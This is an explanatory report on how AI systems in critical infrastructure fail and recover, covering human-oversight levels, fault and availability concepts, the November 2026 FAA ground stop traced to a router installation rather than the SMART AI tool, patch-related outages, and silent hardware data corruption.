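# Resilience of AI systems in critical infrastructure: how they fail through hardware faults, software defects, human error and attacks

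## What AI does in infrastructure and what resilience means

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, telecoms, transport and payments, whose loss would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. OpenMined notes in *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* that the US definition used in Presidential Policy Directive 21 covers both physical and virtual assets. Private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators.

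Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Engineers traditionally wrote the rules in that software by hand. Operators are now adding learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Examples include models that forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from years of past demand, and much of the software that steers driverless cars. Resilience is the ability to keep essential services going during a disturbance and to recover afterwards. Whether learned components increase or reduce resilience depends on how they fail, how soon somebody notices, and what can take over.

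### Three degrees of authority

How much harm a wrong output can do depends first of all on what stands between the output and the equipment. It helps to separate three degrees of authority:

1. AI that advises a person. The software produces a forecast, a warning or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do about it, which may be nothing.
2. AI that acts after approval. The software prepares a specific action, say a new setpoint (the target value for something like temperature or pressure), and carries it out once a person has agreed.
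3. AI that acts alone. The output goes straight to the equipment. People may be watching, but the action does not wait for them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, distinguish passive AI from active AI that directly influences control. Their guidance for plant operators, written with seven partner agencies, says that recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing change-approval process. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, and they say that large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes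 of oversight and matches them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences.

Arrangements in which AI acts only after a person approves are the hardest to judge from outside. Approval works as a check only while that person can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes the manual skills needed to do this. If a plant's operators click "accept" on every proposal, the AI is effectively acting alone, even though approval is formally required.

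Many operators also seem not to know whether their AI can write to the control system. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed industrial operators in 2026, and Help Net Security reported the results in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Thirty-seven percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. These are respondents' own accounts, and nobody inspected the equipment to check them. A plausible cause of the uncertainty is that a typical installation involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of the three documents whether the combined system can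 send commands.

### Where AI is in use, and how thin the evidence is

The best-documented use of AI in energy is forecasting. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* lists demand forecasting and predictive maintenance (estimating when a machine will need repair) among current uses in sectors such as energy and water. CISA and its partners add that vendors now supply operators with equipment that has built-in models for predicting grid frequency. Operators normally treat these forecasts as advice, though downstream software may act on them without anyone reading them.

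The clearest example of AI acting alone is in transport. Waymo's cars carry passengers in Atlanta through the Uber app with nobody in the driver's seat, according to a guest column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026). No person approves the car's decisions before it acts, and such approval would hardly be practical at a junction.

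Fraud detection is the standard use of AI in finance. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives it as an example of a use specific to that sector. Banks differ in how much authority they give the model. One bank may have an analyst review a suspicious payment, while another may let the same model block the card immediately.

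The evidence on AI use in telecoms is weaker. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) list the protection of communications networks among the functions for which AI is becoming essential, but they describe a trend rather than record who has installed what. Crichton and colleagues had communications representatives at their June 2024 workshop, but the AI uses they compiled beforehand cover only finance, water and energy.

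The gap extends beyond telecoms. RAND Europe, which is building a monitoring framework with the UK's AI Security Institute, finds "limited visibility" of where operators deploy AI, how far they depend on it and whether they could recover from its failure. Crichton and colleagues had earlier found that federal reports on AI in infrastructure often did not specify whether a system was a text-generating model or an older kind of predictor, and that many of the uses in the literature existed only in laboratories or limited trials. In 2024 they found no explicit example of generative AI in OT. The 37% in the SANS survey is consistent with this because it includes pilots and every kind of AI. Older techniques have a long history in infrastructure, where software that scans security logs for anomalies goes back to the 1990s. There is therefore good reason to believe that AI is widely used, but much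 less evidence of how deeply any given sector depends on it.

### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, people use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably, which makes accidents hard to describe. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is a defect or other cause of an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure is wrong service, seen from outside. A fault can lie dormant for years before some input activates it, and many errors never become failures, because a backup masks them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it.

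In a hypothetical example, a water company uses a model to predict the next day's demand from the flow through a main pipe, measured in cubic metres per hour. A technician replaces the flow meter with one that reports in litres per second. The true flow is 360 cubic metres per hour, so the new meter correctly sends 100, but the software reads this as 100 cubic metres per hour.

- The fault is the mismatch of units. It also needed an older weakness, namely software that never checked which unit it was receiving. Avižienis and colleagues call such a weakness a vulnerability: an internal fault that lets an external one do harm.
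- The error is the figure in the model's memory, too low by a factor of 3.6.
- The failure comes when the model delivers a forecast that is far too low.

The chain then repeats one level up, in the program that schedules the pumps. The bad forecast is an external fault for this program, the error is a plan with too few pumping hours, and the failure is a tank that does not fill. Customers experience this failure as a dry tap. A second meter on the same pipe, or a dispatcher who noticed that the forecast was absurd, could have stopped the chain at the error stage.

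In the example, the meter worked, the model ran, and the wrong forecast arrived on time in the right format. This is a silent failure, meaning wrong output delivered without a crash, an alarm or an error message. (The 2004 paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. The meaning here corresponds to its "unsignaled" failure of content.) Engineers often design equipment to stop when something goes wrong, because the systems around it can detect a stop and respond. A wrong but plausible number doesn't trigger that response.

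The vocabulary is harder to apply to learned components. An investigator can usually find the defective line in a set of written rules, but a model can give a bad answer without having one, for instance because conditions have moved away from its training data (distribution shift). It can also be unclear whether a failure has occurred. Every demand forecast is somewhat off, so somebody has to decide how far off counts as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues, writing long before current systems existed, judge failure against what the system is for as well as its written specification, and accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

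### Reliability, availability and the cost of not noticing

*Availability*, a NASA note (Adams, 2016), defines reliability as the probability that an item will perform its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Availability, unlike reliability, takes downtime into account. It is the probability that a repairable item is working at a given moment, or equivalently the share of time it spends working.

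Availability and reliability can differ a good deal. A component that runs for 1,000 hours on average between failures and needs one hour of repair is available 99.9% of the time. If failures arrive at a constant rate, its chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/1,000), or about 98% for a day and 49% for a 30-day month. Availability is probably the figure to look at for a fraud filter, while a passenger in a driverless car cares more about reliability over the length of the trip.

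Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *Understanding availability*, computes availability from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair. Its repair figure includes the time that passes before anybody starts repairing. For learned components it is better to write that part out separately:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + time to detect + time to repair)

The table applies this to the same component, first with immediate detection and then with 99 hours of wrong output before anyone notices. The last column shows what a monitor would record if it registered only crashes and repairs.

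| | Time to detect | Time to repair | True availability | Availability on a crash monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure noticed at once | 0 hours | 1 hour | 1,000 / 1,001 = 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Failure unnoticed for 99 hours | 99 hours | 1 hour | 1,000 / 1,100 = 90.9% | 1,099 / 1,100 = 99.9% |

Over a year of continuous use, 99.9% means about nine hours of wrong or missing service, and 90.9% means about 33 days. The component is equally reliable in both rows, and the crew repairs it equally fast. Worse, the two cases look identical on the crash monitor, because silent failures are missing from the statistics an operator would use to find them.

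An operator can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. In the bad case, halving the repair time adds about 0.04 of a percentage point to availability. Restoring 99.9% availability through better components alone would take 100,000 hours between failures, more than eleven years. Cutting detection time from 99 hours to nine raises availability to 99.0%.

A faster detector can still miss real failures and raise false alarms. Suppose a check runs every hour and wrongly raises the alarm 1% of the time, while a real failure happens about once every 1,000 hours. Staff will then see about ten false alarms for each real failure, and may well learn to ignore the alarm. For this reason, CISA and its partners count alarm errors among the risks of AI in operational technology (OT), and tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones.

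The formula treats a component as either right or wrong, but a learned component may be right on most inputs and wrong on a few at the same time. The formula also measures time but not the harm a failure causes. Pendleton and colleagues note that when a model fails at a bank, somebody may get an unneeded fraud alert, but if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry".

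Resilience is a property of the whole service, including the people who run it. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) describes it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Two services with the same availability can differ in resilience. Imagine two water companies that use the same forecasting model, each with 99.9% availability, until a storm cuts both off from the cloud service that runs it. One company falls back on a printed pumping schedule that the night shift has practised with, and its customers notice nothing. The other has no schedule and nobody on duty who remembers how to work without the forecast.

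### Dependence in both directions

The storm example depends on the fact that AI needs infrastructure too. It runs in data centres, which need power and water, and it reaches its users over telecoms networks. Pendleton and colleagues centre their account on this point, writing that as grids, transport and communications come to rely on AI, "the dependencies run both ways".

When dependencies form a loop rather than a chain, a failure can disable a tool needed to manage it. For example, if a grid operator uses a forecast from a distant data centre powered by the same grid, a power cut can take away the forecast that the operator was relying on to respond. Backup generators reduce this risk, as does running the forecast on the operator's own premises. But someone must first notice the loop, and the limited visibility that RAND Europe describes makes that less likely.

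Others draw the same connection but propose different remedies. Kolasky, one of the Carnegie co-authors, argues separately in *From Code to Concrete* for stress tests of the infrastructure AI depends on, so that the failure of one component does not cause a system-wide outage. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure because one attack on it could cascade through several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, adds that the energy supply AI needs will not last long without secure OT. Lee has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs Dragos, a company that sells OT security, but the energy supply does depend on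 secure OT.

In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI adoption is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course, and they argue that safeguards that are affordable now may not be later. The comparison is suggestive, but neither it nor the patchy evidence on deployment can establish how soon that might happen.

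Dependence on an AI system can build up without anyone deciding on it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. They suggest measuring one system's trust in another by how far it lacks the means to tolerate the other's failures. By that measure, a utility that lets its manual procedures lapse has increased its trust in its AI, whether or not anybody there has checked how well the AI performs.

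## A network failure beside an AI system: the US flight stoppage of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, kept almost all departing flights on the ground for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. Three days earlier the FAA had extended an AI planning tool called SMART to the whole country, and people soon asked whether the tool was to blame. The public evidence points instead to a router, a device that directs data between parts of a network, at a small radio site in Arkansas.

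### From one router to 17 control centres

L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and runs the network that carries radio and radar data between the FAA's sites. It is replacing old copper lines with fibre and installing routers from Juniper, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) brand, alongside the older Cisco ones still in use. The FAA had little choice about the change at El Dorado, Arkansas. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explains in KUAF's *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop* (2026) that the telecom provider was going to decommission the copper line.

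The fullest official account comes from Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, who presented preliminary findings to a House subcommittee on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes his testimony at length. Together with the FAA's statement of 15 November, it gives this sequence:

1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install the new router at El Dorado, did not succeed and suspended the work. At about the same time L3Harris replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.
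2. On 13 November the technician returned. The primary fibre line had a defect that he did not know about, and it prevented the router from configuring itself properly. After considerable difficulty he "forced it through", in Bedford's words.
3. The resulting configuration set off a flood of signalling messages over the backup copper line. Equipment at Amarillo began flooding the network as well.
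4. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the network received some 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable.
5. Radio and radar data became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 Air Route Traffic Control Centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and at several facilities that handle approaches. The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m.
6. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and the network stabilised. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

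MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the FAA's figures for the flood and the affected centres, and IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* gives the time of the order. The stop ended 4 hours 21 minutes after the order and 4 hours 45 minutes after the first trouble, so reports of "four hours" and "nearly five" can both be right. In November investigators could not yet explain why the Amarillo equipment, in place for about three weeks, was also involved.

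The number of messages entering the network was probably only part of the trouble, since a thousand attempts every four to five seconds is only 200 to 250 a second, which seems too few to disable a national network. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that messages had circulated repeatedly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, and repetition can multiply a small flow. For example, if a router copies each message to three others, each of those does the same, and nothing discards the duplicates, one message becomes 243 by the fifth round.

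Cisco's post-mortem is consistent with this account. The Wall Street Journal saw the document and described it in a story that Hindustan Times also published, as *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco concluded that L3Harris had placed Juniper routers at the edge of the network with a broadcasting feature enabled, and that routers with that feature belong nearer the centre.

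Controllers noticed the failure immediately. One near Chicago warned pilots that the facility had lost radio frequencies and automated systems, according to Hindustan Times' *FAA ground stop*. The 17 centres still had some working frequencies and radar feeds, which controllers used to bring down the nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Emergency, police and military flights continued. The ground stop was a fallback, meaning a simpler controller, a manual procedure or a safe state that takes over when the main component cannot be trusted. Every aircraft landed safely, but passengers faced severe disruption.

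Senators asked why the work was scheduled for a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy answered that his department had regarded El Dorado as a remote location with little or no effect on national airspace, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. The FAA generally does maintenance at its major facilities at night and at remote sites during the day. It had judged the blast radius of the change (how much of a system a single fault or change can affect) by the importance of the site, but the blast radius depended on how many other routers the new one could reach.

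Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out that L3Harris had completed 68 earlier installations without incident, as AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. That record was weak evidence that the next installation would be safe. If each installation had a 2% chance of causing a flood, a contractor would still complete 68 without one about a quarter of the time. At the same rate, converting the 3,600 or more routers in the FAA's plan would cause about 72 floods. The earlier sites may also never have combined a defective fibre line with a live copper backup, in which case their success is little guide to the risk at El Dorado.

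### The dispute over the cause

By early December each organisation involved had its own explanation. Bedford cited a bad installation on a defective line. A day later, Duffy mainly blamed how L3Harris had configured and placed the router, and said the router itself was sound. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said the recent move from copper to fibre had made it worse. HPE said its routers "did not fail" and that the device had worked as the installer configured it.

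These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Two routers can be incompatible under one setting and compatible under another, which is roughly what Duffy and Cisco both say. A router can also do exactly what its configuration specifies and still bring down the network. In the vocabulary of faults, errors and failures, the fibre defect, the broadcasting feature and the older routers' inability to cope were all faults, and the flood may have required all three. The parties disagree about which fault to call the cause, which affects who pays.

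The fibre defect helps to explain why the trouble started at El Dorado on that day, but not how one remote site could disturb 17 control centres. Bedford conceded to the House subcommittee that the episode had exposed a flaw in the network's design.

L3Harris said it had asked "the router manufacturer" for a software modification, but HPE told the Associated Press that it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire (2026). These statements would both be true if the request went to Cisco, as people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

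Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding its logs from that day. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had begun reviewing them at its headquarters on 14 November. Bedford said that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, so Bedford's account of what the technician knew and did must rest on other evidence. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. Until that work is done, every detailed explanation comes from a party with something at stake, including the FAA, whose department is asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

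### Why the cancellation counts differ

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, counted 9,132 for the disruption. The gap seems to come mostly from whose flights each count includes. The FAA's figure covers all operators, and the major airlines account for 9,082 of it, close to FlightAware's total.

The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on Al Jazeera, reports more than 9,000 cancellations for Friday and more than 5,000 for Saturday, while The Straits Times reports more than 18,000 over three days. The three-day total fits better with the FAA's broad count for Friday (12,462) than with the narrower one, since the broad count plus 5,000 for Saturday is already about 17,500.

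None of these figures isolates the effect of the ground stop, and the FAA warns that some of the flights would have been cancelled anyway. On the following Monday, a quiet day, airlines cancelled 73 of 25,586 flights, or 0.3%, according to data from the analytics firm Cirium reported by Boston 25 News. Judging by that rate, the ground stop and its knock-on effects probably account for most of the major airlines' cancellations. The comparison can't show whether the same is true of the other 3,380 cancellations in the FAA's count, because smaller operators may cancel for different reasons.

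### The AI tool that people suspected

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. According to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, the $875 million system uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will be congested and identify other routes. A team near Washington reviews the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers. SMART advises people and does not direct aircraft. iAfrica's *FAA’s New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop* quotes Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of its developer, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), as saying of the human operators, "They are the decider".

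The FAA first tried SMART around Washington in the autumn. According to the agency's own figures, the tool helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. Savings on successful reroutes don't measure how often the tool gave poor advice. On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres.

The timing was the main reason for suspicion. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, called it "too much coincidence", although she thought the rollout was starting that same day and said she did not know whether the two were linked. House Democrats had already raised doubts about the tool in October, before the ground stop, when they asked the Government Accountability Office to audit it. They complained that frontline staff had received little training and that the AI might invent safety-critical information.

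Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on the Friday evening that there was no initial indication of a link, but that "you just can't rule out anything at this point". Duffy and Bedford denied a connection the next day. ASI's denial covered SMART, all its other products and its integration with the FAA's systems.

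Everyone who denies a link has an interest in denying it, so the physical evidence matters more than their denials. A failure of SMART would most likely have produced bad routing advice or none, but controllers lost reliable radio and radar that afternoon. The network also recovered after L3Harris blocked two sites where it had recently worked on routers, which is hard to explain if the trouble started in a planning tool near Washington.

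A weaker version of the suspicion is still possible. SMART's data feeds might have added traffic to the network and left it with less room to absorb the flood. Three kinds of evidence would test this:

- The network logs could establish whether SMART's feeds crossed the affected links at all, and whether traffic on those links rose after 10 November.
- SMART's own operating records could establish whether it kept running while the network recovered. If it did, blocking the routers was enough to end the failure.
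- Engineers could rebuild the El Dorado connection in a laboratory, with both makes of router, a defective fibre line and a copper backup, but without SMART. If the flood appeared anyway, SMART was unnecessary to it.

L3Harris has already taken the routers from both sites to Florida for diagnostic testing, according to AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation*. The tests would not persuade a sceptic unless an outside body repeated or observed them.

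### The other outages and the patching claim

The ground stop came during a run of outages at large organisations. Microsoft's email service had failed the day before. JPMorgan Chase customers lost access to banking services on Monday 16 November, and on Tuesday Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures. By Wednesday a common explanation was circulating: AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly, so organisations are rushing to install patches (updates that close those flaws), and hurried patches break things. If this is right, AI contributed to the outages without any AI component failing. Attackers' use of AI adds to the pressure to patch, but that isn't a component failure either.

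Much of the claim rests on anonymous sources. Three of them told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed patches were to blame for the outages. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and notes that her outlet had not verified it. The table lists such claims beside the organisations' public explanations, most of which appear in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

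| Organisation | Explanation on the record | Patching claim from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Router installation during a move from copper to fibre | Nothing specific to the FAA |
| Microsoft | A latent defect that made servers unresponsive under certain loads | Nothing specific to Microsoft |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Wall Street executives reportedly blamed rushed patches, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to "banking outages" |
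| NSA | "Temporary degradation" during scheduled routine maintenance | The NSA reportedly blamed rushed patches, and the same spokesperson linked its outage to them |
| Apple | An internal update, with no details | Nothing specific to Apple |

Warner's spokesperson made the remark to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. It carries some weight because Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and may well have heard from the NSA directly, but it is still second-hand. The public explanations from the NSA and JPMorgan are consistent with a bad patch, since patching is a form of maintenance and a patch can contain a bug, but neither organisation has publicly confirmed one.

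Named sources spoke mostly in general terms. Warner said that AI was putting organisations under enormous pressure to patch, often all at once. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed "some of the recent outages" to a deluge of patches but did not say which outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outages resulted from many institutions patching and upgrading old systems. He also told a House committee that there was no evidence the outages were linked, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

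Clayton's two statements can both be true, because the outages could have had no technical connection and still have shared a source of pressure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent units fail together for one reason, and a rush to patch could be such a reason across a whole economy. However, the head of the US bank regulator, Jonathan Gould, called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident", though his agency still plans to investigate.

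There is good evidence of pressure to patch quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully. He expects the disruption to pass once they have fixed the underlying flaws, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

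It is less clear whether all this haste is necessary. According to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, researchers had publicly documented about 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, and attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of them, or just over 1%. Nobody can reliably predict which flaws attackers will exploit, so operators cannot tell which patches they could safely take longer to test. Publishing a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes.

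T.J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail Technologies, argued that coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". He gave no figures for how often large organisations have outages in an ordinary week, or for how much attention journalists give to a fifth or sixth outage after the first few have made news, and both are needed to calculate that probability.

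The patching claim does not explain the whole week, because public accounts of the ground stop describe a planned change of line and router, not a patch. Microsoft's account also fits the claim poorly, since a latent defect is already in the system, although a patch could have created the conditions that activated it. The claim is plausible but unproven for the banks and the NSA. Change records would settle it by showing what each organisation had changed just before the outage, why, and whether service returned when staff removed the change.

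### AT&T in January 1990

A change that engineers intended as an improvement had brought down a national network long before AI could have played any part. On 15 January 1990 AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States broke down for about nine hours, and roughly half of the calls that people attempted did not go through. AT&T traced the collapse to new software that it had loaded the previous month onto all 114 of its long-distance switches, the computers that route calls. The software was supposed to make recovery from faults faster. It worked like this:

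1. A switch in New York developed a minor fault. It signalled its neighbours to stop sending calls and reset itself, which took a few seconds.
2. When the switch came back, it resumed sending call messages. Under the new software, a neighbour treated the first such message as a sign that the switch was working again, and began updating its records.
3. If a second message arrived within about a hundredth of a second, during the update, a misplaced instruction in the program caused the neighbour to overwrite data it needed.
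4. The neighbour detected the damage and reset itself. On its return it sent call messages to its own neighbours, which exposed them to the same defect.

A rough calculation explains why the trouble lasted through the afternoon and into the evening. Suppose a recovering switch sends each neighbour λ messages a second at random moments. The chance that a second message arrives within a hundredth of a second of the first is 1 − e^(−0.01λ). Suppose also that each switch has 50 neighbours. These numbers are invented, but they show the effect of load:

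| Messages per second to each neighbour (λ) | Chance of a crash at each neighbour | Neighbours that crash, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 32 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5 |

The resets continue as long as each recovering switch knocks out more than one other on average, and they die out when that average falls below one. AT&T's engineers could therefore stop the collapse by reducing the number of messages, even before they had found the misplaced instruction. They then went back to the older version of the software.

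The New York fault was trivial, and the other switches worked properly until they received messages from a recovering neighbour. Spare capacity elsewhere gave little protection because every switch had the same defect, a clear case of common-cause failure. Mixing different equipment protects against a shared defect, but it also creates connections between unlike devices that engineers have to test. The FAA's network in 2026 had routers from two manufacturers, and L3Harris blames the mixture for the failure.

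### The pattern of older network failures

The FAA's network had also failed in a similar way before. In November 2009 a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* gives the timeline. The 2009 failure shares a pattern with those of 1990 and 2026.

| | Discrete fault | Visible loss of service | Spread through overload | Repair |
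|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | A misplaced instruction in new software | Calls did not connect | Recovering switches sent messages that crashed their neighbours | Engineers cut the message load, then restored the older software |
| FAA, 2009 | A new router that set off automatic route changes | Flight-plan services failed | Routers became overloaded, and routes seemed to disappear across the network | A technician removed the router card |
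| FAA, 2026 | A router installation on a defective fibre line | Radio and radar became unreliable | Repeated messages overwhelmed older routers | L3Harris blocked two sites, and the FAA had the broadcasting function disabled |

"Discrete" here means that an investigator can point to a particular instruction, device or setting. A failure may involve more than one such fault, as at El Dorado, but each is either present or absent, and engineers can usually reproduce the failure by putting them back.

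Visible failures can still be hard to locate. In 2009 the outage began eight minutes after the installation did, and everybody affected knew that something was wrong. Engineers needed just over three hours to isolate the problem, about four fifths of the time until the technician pulled out the card. The alarms for overloaded processors had not gone off, and the symptoms appeared in routers all over the network. In 2026 it again took hours to find the source, this time with the help of an FAA employee. According to Cisco's post-mortem, L3Harris's delay in detecting the instability prolonged the disruption. Overload makes the source harder to find because the equipment that reports trouble is often far from the equipment that caused it.

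The pattern has exceptions. In September 2025, flights stopped for about five hours at Dallas's two main airports after two fibre cables were cut. The cuts affected both the main and backup data paths, according to an American Airlines executive in CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure that the redundant systems worked. Nothing in that account involves overload, and there was no recent change to undo, so crews had to make physical repairs.

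Undoing a change that caused a failure is quick and requires little understanding of the fault, as long as the old setup still exists. AT&T, for example, could reload its earlier software. The FAA has disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers and suspended further installations, but it cannot keep using copper lines because telecom companies are discontinuing them. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 of the new routers, but only 69 were in operation.

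## Hardware faults: processors that compute wrong answers

The network failures of 1990, 2009 and 2026 cut off service, so people soon noticed them. A faulty processor or memory may instead return a wrong value without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Large AI models are heavily exposed to processor errors because a single answer takes billions of arithmetic operations, and training a model can take thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the models can also tolerate many small errors. The harm depends on which number is wrong and by how much.

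### How a chip comes to return wrong values

A modern processor does its arithmetic with billions of tiny switches called transistors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), a study of Meta's data centres, describes how defects and wear can cause wrong results. Radiation is a separate cause.

- **Manufacturing defects.** A transistor may come out of the factory slightly misshapen, or a signal may reach the next part of the circuit too late. Factory tests miss some of these chips.
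- **Early failures.** Some chips pass every test and become faulty after weeks or months of work.
- **Ageing.** Heavily used parts of a chip can degrade faster than the rest, and the whole chip wears out if it stays in service beyond its rated life.
- **Radiation.** A cosmic ray can flip a stored bit (a 0 or a 1) in a healthy chip. The value stays wrong until something overwrites it, but the chip is undamaged.

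The standard protection is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores a few check bits beside each block of data. When the processor reads the block, the memory recalculates the check bits. If one bit has flipped, the mismatches between the stored and recalculated check bits identify it, and the memory flips it back. Common versions can detect but not repair two flipped bits in a block, and may miss larger errors. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate that ECC cuts the error rate of on-chip memory a thousandfold.

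ECC cannot detect that a number was wrong before it reached the memory. If a faulty multiplier returns 5 for 2 × 3, the memory calculates correct check bits for 5 and stores it without reporting an error. Many arithmetic circuits have no comparable protection.

Dixit and colleagues traced one such fault to a single core (one of the independent calculating units in a processor). Core 59 correctly computed 1.1^52 as 142, after rounding down, but returned 0 for 1.1^53, which should be 156. A program that used this calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and skipped them, so they went missing from a database. The machine's error logs showed no fault. The core's other mistakes were less obvious. It gave 32,809 for 1.1^107, according to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), when the right answer is 26,854. As a forecast of electricity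 demand in megawatts, that would be 22% too high but might still look believable on a cold day.

### What one flipped bit does

Computers commonly store a number such as 0.5 in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign *s*, eight bits give an exponent *E*, and the other 23 give a fraction *F*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/2^23)

For 0.5, *s* is 0, *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *F* is 0, which gives 2^(−1). The effect of a flip depends on where it lands:

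| Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | about 6 × 10^−8 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any of the next six exponent bits | 0.125 or less | less than 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

When 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping any one of 31 of its bits changes the value by 1 or less. Flipping the remaining bit, the top exponent bit, changes the stored exponent *E* from 126 to 254, and the value becomes 2^127.

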